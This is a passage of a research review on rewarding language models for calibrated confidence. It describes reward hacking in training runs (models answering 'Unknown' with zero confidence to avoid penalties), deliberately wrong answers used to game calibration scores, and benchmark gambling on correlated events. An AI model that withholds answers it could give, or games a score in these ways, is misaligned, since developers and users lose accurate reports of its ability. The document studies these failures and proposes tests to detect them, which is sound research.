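| Model and data | Before | Correctness only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 25% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | 16% | 42% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
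| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 44% | 66% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | 28% | 42% | 42% | 29% | 10% |
| Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | 31% | 44% | 42% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath | 33% | 45% | 70% | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA | 30% | 40% | 42% | 30% | 42% |

With k = 2, Qwen 2.5 gave up completely on DeepMath but hardly at all on BigMath. Its accuracy before training probably explains the difference, though Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work. The model already solved 45% of the easiest third of BigMath, close to the 50% above which trying earns more reward on average than answering "Unknown", so it could learn from its successes and soon pass that threshold. It solved no more than 20% of any third of DeepMath, so "Unknown" earned more reward almost everywhere from the start. Qwen 3, which started at 44% on the easiest third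 of DeepMath, didn't give up there.

A model also has to be able to identify hard questions to give up selectively. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 finished with 32% accuracy under k = 2, but its stated confidence averaged 46%. It apparently couldn't identify the problems it was unable to solve. The missing texts in the modified HotpotQA make such questions much easier to identify.

Gemma 4 doesn't fit the pattern. The logarithmic reward makes giving up worthwhile on any question with less than a 65% chance of success, a wider range than under k = 2. Yet Gemma 4 gave up often with k = 2 and rarely with the logarithmic reward. It trained for only 60 steps, so chance in the early attempts may have mattered more.

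After training for correctness alone, Qwen 3 produced badly formatted output more than half the time in the final test on DeepMath, which probably explains its 45% score. The high figures for the hackable rewards in that row therefore aren't evidence that those rewards teach mathematics better.

A safe reward can still slow learning. The theorem describes which behaviour earns the most reward once the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, but these models started out very overconfident. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 gave its DeepMath answers an average confidence of 93% and was right 16% of the time. With k = 1, an answer with a true chance p and a stated confidence c has an expected reward of 2pc − c², which is negative whenever c is more than twice p. At 16% and 93% it is about −0.57, so even under the safe reward, giving up would have earned more than the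 model's initial behaviour. The model could also avoid the penalty by stating lower confidence, and with k = 1 it mostly did.

Harsher penalties on overconfidence make this phase more difficult. The reward that counts all quiz thresholds equally is non-hackable, but it penalizes confident mistakes about as heavily as the logarithmic loss. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 reached 26% on DeepMath, compared with 41% for k = 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that the penalty steers an overconfident model toward its low-confidence answers, which are less often right, so the model has fewer successes to learn from.

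The evidence comes from small models, and some of the runs were unstable. Training collapsed for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, under both safe and unsafe rewards. Tan and colleagues also repeated several runs that had gone wrong and reported the results of the repeats. Differences of one or two points between safe schemes are not convincing, but the large differences on the modified HotpotQA are, especially since k = 2 lowered accuracy in all three models.

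### When "Unknown" is the better answer

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is right one time in five, particularly when the necessary texts are missing. Answering "Unknown" counts as hacking only if the developer did not want the model to do it.

In their training runs, the reward had a large effect on abstention. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, as judged by another language model. The rate was 6% after training for correctness alone, 25% with k = 1, 53% with k = 2, and 66% with the logarithmic reward. The k = 1 model also answered slightly fewer hard questions correctly than the one trained for correctness alone (19% against 21%), which fits the tiny reward that k = 1 gives for answers unlikely to be right.

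Developers can design a reward that encourages a model to abstain. Tan and colleagues start with a safe scheme, choose a confidence a, and subtract f(a) from the reward for each right answer and g(a) from the reward for each wrong one. An honest model's expected reward then decreases as its chance of success rises toward a, and increases as that chance rises above a. They describe a as the threshold below which abstaining is better than trying.

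That description is misleading if the model can give up entirely. With the k = 1 reward, the construction gives an honest attempt with probability p of success an expected reward of (p − a)², while giving up earns a². Trying is therefore better only when p is above 2a. If a is 30%, an attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 0.04 on average and giving up earns 0.09. A developer who wants the model to abstain below 30% should set a at 15%. Kalai and co-authors' quiz is easier to use here because its threshold is the break-even point.

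### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Some developers reward only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and co-authors, treats confidence as a bet. A model that states confidence c receives log(c) for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, after clipping and rescaling. The paper proves that an optimal model under this reward is perfectly calibrated. But a model that always answers "Unknown" with confidence 0 is also perfectly calibrated and gets the highest possible reward. When Tan and colleagues trained all three models on the logarithmic reward alone, accuracy fell to almost zero.

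One way around this is to train the answer by another method. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses four abdominal diseases. One part names the most likely disease and states a confidence from 0 to 10. Another part reads this output and decides whether to order a further test or make a diagnosis. The developers used labelled examples to train the first part to name the correct disease, but excluded the position where the confidence goes. They then trained the confidence with the betting reward, and alternated these two stages with the other training stages.

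The labelled examples push the model back toward correct diagnoses if the betting reward draws it away from them. The conflict remains, because both stages change the same model. If the model hacks the reward by giving a deliberately wrong hypothesis with a confidence of 0, the patient might get unnecessary tests.

A stricter separation would apply the confidence reward only to the words that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer. The model would then gain nothing by changing its answer to suit its confidence. Tan and colleagues instead applied the combined reward to the whole response because they wanted to improve reasoning and calibration together. Their third condition matters in this setting.

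### Do rewards over groups of answers reopen error cancelling?

The training algorithms in these experiments compare each attempt's reward with the average reward of all the attempts at the same question. This doesn't create a new way to cheat, because an attempt can't change the others' rewards. With eight attempts, the difference between one attempt's reward and the overall average is 7/8 of the difference between its reward and the average of the other seven. The incentive is therefore the same as in Kilgour and Gerchak's contests, where each forecaster's payment is their own score minus the average of the others' scores.

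Puri and colleagues train a model to list several candidate answers, such as three possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the set. Each answer has its own penalty, so an error on one can't offset an error on another. With three answers, averaging divides each penalty by three, which amounts to k = 1/3. An answer with a 10% chance of being right then adds 0.07 to the expected reward, seven times as much as under k = 1.

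The accuracy results are consistent with this. In a medical test, the average number of right diagnoses was 0.77 with the confidence penalty and 0.79 without it. On a modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.27 with or without the penalty.

Puri and colleagues also measure the calibration of the whole set, but only as a diagnostic. When a question has a single right answer, this measure compares the sum of the confidences with how often the set contains the right answer. A model with true probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10% would do equally well by stating 30% for all three, because both sum to 90%. Used as a reward, the measure would encourage models to merge forecasts as described earlier.

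A developer who rewarded a model for low ECE across a whole training batch would create more serious problems. The model makes each attempt in a batch without seeing the outcomes of the others, so it couldn't respond to a run of bad luck. But it could learn to offset a lasting bias. If its 80% answers tend to be right less than 80% of the time, it could also state 80% for answers it is certain of, like the player of the calibration game in the second section.

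Human forecasters who try to game a running calibration score can run out of suitable events, but a language model can give wrong answers on purpose. If 70 out of 100 answers stated at 60% confidence are right, the model can add 17 deliberately wrong answers at 60% and bring the share of right answers down to almost exactly 60%. This lowers accuracy, so a large enough reward for correct answers would deter it. Scoring each answer separately with a proper scoring rule avoids the problem.

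*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma et al., 2026) rewards the model for a small absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that this rule isn't proper. Suppose the measure were the share of right answers in eight attempts. The best report would then be the median share instead of the mean. With a 30% chance of success, the median is two out of eight, so the best report would be 25%. With a 5% chance, all eight attempts fail about two thirds of the time, so the best report would be 0%. These errors are small and shrink as the number of attempts grows. With a single attempt, the rule would become the absolute difference from the first section, and the best report would always be 0% or 100%.

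### Overconfidence without strategy

A model that answers "Unknown" with confidence 0 under a hackable reward accurately reports its confidence but misrepresents its ability, because it withholds an answer it might have got right. By contrast, an overconfident model gives its best answer and overstates the chance that it is right, which lowers its score under a proper reward.

Most of the miscalibration in these experiments was ordinary overconfidence. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered 28% of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 81%. After training for correctness alone, it answered 42% correctly and stated an average confidence of 97%. That reward neither favours nor discourages high confidence.

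The training algorithm can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is proper. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced one such bias to GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides the reward differences within each group of attempts by their standard deviation. The effect is clearest when all the attempts forecast the same uncertain event.

Suppose the forecasts cluster around r, the true probability is p, and the reward is the negative Brier loss. A forecast slightly above r, by an amount d, gains about 2(1 − r)d on the others if the event happens and loses about 2rd if it doesn't. The expected gain is

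2d × [p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r] = 2d(p − r),

which is zero when r = p, as it should be. But the spread of rewards in the group is also proportional to 1 − r when the event happens and to r when it doesn't. Dividing by it cancels those factors and leaves a gain or loss of the same size, so the expected gain is proportional to

d × [p − (1 − p)] = d(2p − 1).

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, whatever the model's current forecast. If an event has a 70% chance, training therefore pushes the forecasts all the way toward 100%. The division in effect turns the Brier score into the absolute difference, which is an improper score. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their training for this reason.

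Some errors have nothing to do with incentives. In three early runs, Qwen 2.5's average confidence settled at about 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. One response stated that the answer came directly from the text, then gave a confidence of 10. The model was probably using a scale from 0 to 10. One of these runs rewarded only correctness, so reporting low confidence could not have increased the reward in that run.

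To tell hacking from such mistakes, a developer can train a second copy of the model for correctness alone and compare the two models' answers. If the confidence reward changes only the stated numbers, accuracy should stay about the same. If accuracy falls mainly on hard questions while calibration improves, the model is probably giving up on those questions. The developer can then ask it for a best guess on the questions it declined, with no reward or penalty for confidence, and see how many it gets right.

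## Language models shown their own track record

A language model can respond to its score without any training if it reads about its past results before making its next forecast. Its operator can put those results in the prompt, let the model keep notes on how its forecasts turned out, or give it access to a public leaderboard.

To cancel past errors, a language model has to see its record and know that it will be scored on calibration. Operators often explain the metric. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for instance, explains the Brier reward with a worked example but includes no past scores. The model also needs suitable questions, and those with near-certain answers are the easiest to recognize. It also needs a reason to try to improve its score, such as an instruction in the prompt or a habit from training. The arithmetic is easy for any model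 that can run code.

### Fifty scored rounds in the prompt

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most direct test so far, had four models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model stated its confidence in each answer and received a logarithmic score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187.

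The researchers then placed a transcript of the game before every question in three other tests, on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. The transcript listed each answer, confidence and score, along with the running total, accuracy and average confidence. It also labelled the model "overconfident" if its average confidence was more than five points above its accuracy, or "underconfident" if it was more than five points below.

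The table shows averages over the four models and three tests. The last column gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Added to the question | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 64.1% |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 65.8% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 69.2% |
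| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 67.7% |

Fang and colleagues report that the full method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 58%. Most of that reduction comes from the instruction to think step by step. The track record alone reduced ECE by about a tenth and didn't improve accuracy.

Seeing their record seems mainly to have made the models less confident. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, ECE fell from 0.534 without the record to 0.474 with it, while accuracy fell from 39% to 37%. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell from about 93% to about 84%. ECE also fell slightly for the two strongest models, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

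These results don't look like error cancelling, because both the ECE and the Brier score improved. Error cancelling would have lowered the ECE while worsening the Brier score. The models also couldn't offset past errors in the 50-round record, because their test answers were never added to it.

### Learning from profits and losses

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure lost $1, and the model saw the result and its total profit before the next offer. Half the tasks could be solved by all the models and half by none, and the 512 trials covered every possible order of the two kinds.

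Every model remained overconfident, with an average stated chance of success above 50% even on the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, which was the right share, so its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Most models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, so the profitable ones gained mainly by declining more often.

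The running total may also have affected the models' choices. They were generally averse to risk, but most were less so once they had lost more than $2 overall. But their stated probabilities had no direct effect on profit, so the models had nothing to gain by misreporting them.

Feedback can also lower confidence without making it more informative. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six open models whether they or the user had supplied a word earlier in a conversation. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, accuracy rose from 38% to 57% for the models' own words and fell from 76% to 57% for the user's, so average accuracy stayed at about 57%. Confidence fell slightly and became less closely related to accuracy.

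### Forecasting agents that see their scores

In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulation that replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. The agents forecast 330 events, can search news articles up to the simulated date, and learn the outcomes as questions resolve. In one version, the daily prompt also lists the score on each newly resolved question and the average score so far.

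For a single answer, this score is the k = 1 reward from the previous section, so it is negative on average when the stated probability is more than twice the true probability. An agent can score zero by assigning no probability to any answer, so a persistently negative average is a clear sign that the stated probabilities are too high.

Goel and colleagues gave five agents the same poor starting forecasts, taken from the weakest agent. All five improved, one of them barely, but none reached an average score of zero, although the prompt repeatedly showed them that their scores were negative. An agent trying only to raise its average could have withdrawn its worst forecasts. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to move away from a bad starting point. But this version of the prompt also included an instruction to change a forecast only if they found specific new evidence, which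 would have discouraged them from lowering their probabilities because of the scores alone.

The improvement doesn't show that the scores helped, since the agents also received thousands of new articles and no comparison group went without scores. Three models did worse when they couldn't keep notes, but those notes contained search results as well as lessons from resolved questions. Some agents became overconfident because they treated their earlier notes as established facts. *ForecastGym* (2026) similarly reports that notes steadied Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts more than they improved them, and that errors in the notes could persist.

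More structured notes may work better. In *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews its resolved forecasts each week and writes lessons for each type of question, including when to be less confident. In all four combinations of two models and two question sets, this method had the lowest average Brier score and ECE among the methods that could be used for real forecasts. General-purpose memory systems helped less consistently. But in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026), corrections fitted to earlier forecasts failed to carry over to later ones.

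### A test for error cancelling

None of these studies distinguishes honest recalibration from error cancelling, and the three that showed models a running score gave them no reason to cancel errors.

| Study | Score the model saw | Why cancelling errors wouldn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Logarithmic score | The score is proper, and test answers didn't join the record |
| Barkan and colleagues | Profit | Stated probabilities didn't affect it |
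| Goel and colleagues | Brier skill score | The score is proper |

Language models exploit visible scores in other settings. In a 2024 study, Pan and co-authors had models revise social media posts over several rounds to attract more engagement. Both engagement and toxicity rose, although the models' weights did not change. The forecasting agents in *FutureSim* showed no comparable skill at raising their score, but they might be more likely to game a calibration measure than a proper score.

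An experiment could test this by randomly assigning agents different track records. For example, each record might show 20 forecasts of 80%. In one record, 12 of those events happened, so the agent looks overconfident. In the other, all 20 happened, so it looks underconfident. Researchers could build both records from the agent's real forecasts by choosing which questions to include. Every forecast of 0% or 100% in both records was right, so an honest agent has no reason to change its near-certain forecasts. The agent then estimates the probability of several statements, some almost certainly true and others almost certainly false.

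| 80% forecasts that came true | New statement | Honest agent says | Error-cancelling agent says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | Almost certainly true | About 100% | 80%, up to 20 times |
| 12 of 20 | Almost certainly false | About 0% | About 0% |
| 20 of 20 | Almost certainly true | About 100% | About 100% |
| 20 of 20 | Almost certainly false | About 0% | 80%, up to 5 times |

An agent that simply becomes timid after criticism might also lower its confidence in true statements. To rule this out, the researchers could tell half the agents that the old record is closed and new forecasts will start a fresh one. An honest or timid agent would learn the same lesson from a closed record as from an open one, but an agent trying to cancel errors would have no past errors to offset. Announcing the Brier score instead of the ECE to some agents would provide a second check.

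If agents gave the telltale answer of 80% in 10% of runs where they could see their record and in 1% of runs where they couldn't, the experiment would need only about 100 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Betting on one event to win a benchmark

Many forecasting benchmarks don't show a model its score, but developers see the scores and can use them to choose which models to enter or keep. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that choosing models this way can favour those that make risky forecasts when many questions depend on the same event.

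In one example, a model in September 2024 forecasts political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out the probabilities under each winner and averages them, but treating one candidate's win as certain gives a better chance of an outstanding score.

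Paleka and colleagues also give a version with coins. A hidden flip of a fair coin decides whether all later flips have a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. The table shows the expected logarithmic loss per flip for forecasters who get no feedback.

| Forecast for heads | If the flips favour heads | If they favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% every time | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 33% every time | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
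| 50% every time (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the gamblers is nearly always ahead. A developer who can enter two models can back both outcomes and almost certainly have the winner.

The honest forecaster does better when it sees the outcomes, because it soon learns which way the flips lean. Without feedback, it would trail the lucky gambler by a total of about 5.7 over 100 flips. With feedback, it trails by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many flips there are. This is because the probability it gives to any sequence of flips is the average of the two gamblers' probabilities, which is at least half the larger one. The average also can't exceed the larger one, so the honest forecaster still can't win.

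Paleka and colleagues have no evidence that current models bet this way, and note that models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. Developers could still accidentally select a model that gambled and got lucky. They recommend testing models over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, since a gambler would guess five independent even-odds events correctly only once in 32 tries.

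### Current contests and benchmarks

Forecasting benchmarks for language models differ in how much agents learn about their own past forecasts.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Does the agent see how its earlier forecasts turned out? |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score | No |
| Prediction Arena | Profit from trading on prediction markets | Yes |
| *FutureSim* | Brier skill score | Yes |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Brier score and logarithmic loss | No |

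ForecastBench has a public leaderboard, and Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots with public standings based on its peer scores. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) withholds both outcomes and market prices, so its agents can't repair their track records or copy the crowd's forecasts. Copying is a concern for ForecastBench because, according to Paleka and colleagues, it scores unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast. A system with no forecasting ability can match that forecast by looking up the current market price.

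Public standings let developers keep whichever version happens to do best. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's Brier loss on a question varies around their common average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 questions, the best of the ten will beat that average by about 0.007 through luck. Adding questions reduces this advantage if the errors are independent, but not if the questions depend on the same election and the versions forecast it differently. Goel and colleagues run each agent three times and report the average, which limits the effect of luck in the model runs.

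A benchmark that ranks by ECE can also favour a forecaster who knows only the base rate, as described in the first section. Paleka and colleagues give the example of predicting which of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance gets a better ECE, but a worse Brier score, than one who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else.

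Errors in recording outcomes can make even a proper score reward a forecaster for reporting something other than their true belief. If a share η of answers are marked wrongly at random, a forecaster who believes the answer is "yes" with probability p should report η + (1 − 2η)p, the probability that it will be marked "yes". With 5% errors, a forecaster who is certain of "yes" should report 95%. Agents that see near-certain forecasts marked wrong may have a good reason to become more cautious, so the experiment proposed above should use questions with undisputed answers.

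### Calibrated models with a miscalibrated average

Operators often average several models' forecasts, and the average can be miscalibrated even if every model is calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two models each have independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the event happens with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, but their average is still 80%. The ECE of the averaged forecast is about 0.10 in the long run.

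*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) claims a different effect, in which models with positively correlated beliefs report probabilities that are too low. In a simulation with five models, this raised the rate of missed events to 7.25 times the rate under truthful reports. Wang calls the reports "strategic" only in the sense that each one minimizes that model's own Brier loss, so the models aren't deliberately gaming anything.

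The proof assumes that the true probability equals the average of the models' beliefs, but two calibrated models can meet this condition only if they always agree. When the first model's belief is 80%, the event must happen 80% of the time, so the second model's belief must also average 80% in those cases, and the same must hold with the models swapped. The theorem therefore doesn't show that calibrated models with different beliefs become jointly miscalibrated. Wang's tests on real data used conventional classifiers for network attacks and card fraud, not language models.

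In the two-model example, correlation makes the average better calibrated, since two models with identical evidence have nothing to add to each other. An operator who sees that events with an average forecast of 80% happen 94% of the time can honestly report 94% instead. But that correction stops working if the models begin to copy each other. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 that could see the average of their forecasts, and the copies moved toward the same predictions, while the predictions of separate runs grew further apart. The prompt promised a peer score, which Goel and colleagues expected to encourage distinct forecasts, but a peer score doesn't penalize copying, for the reason given in the section on public scores. Once the models have copied each other, two forecasts of 80% may reflect a single piece of evidence, and 94% would be too high.
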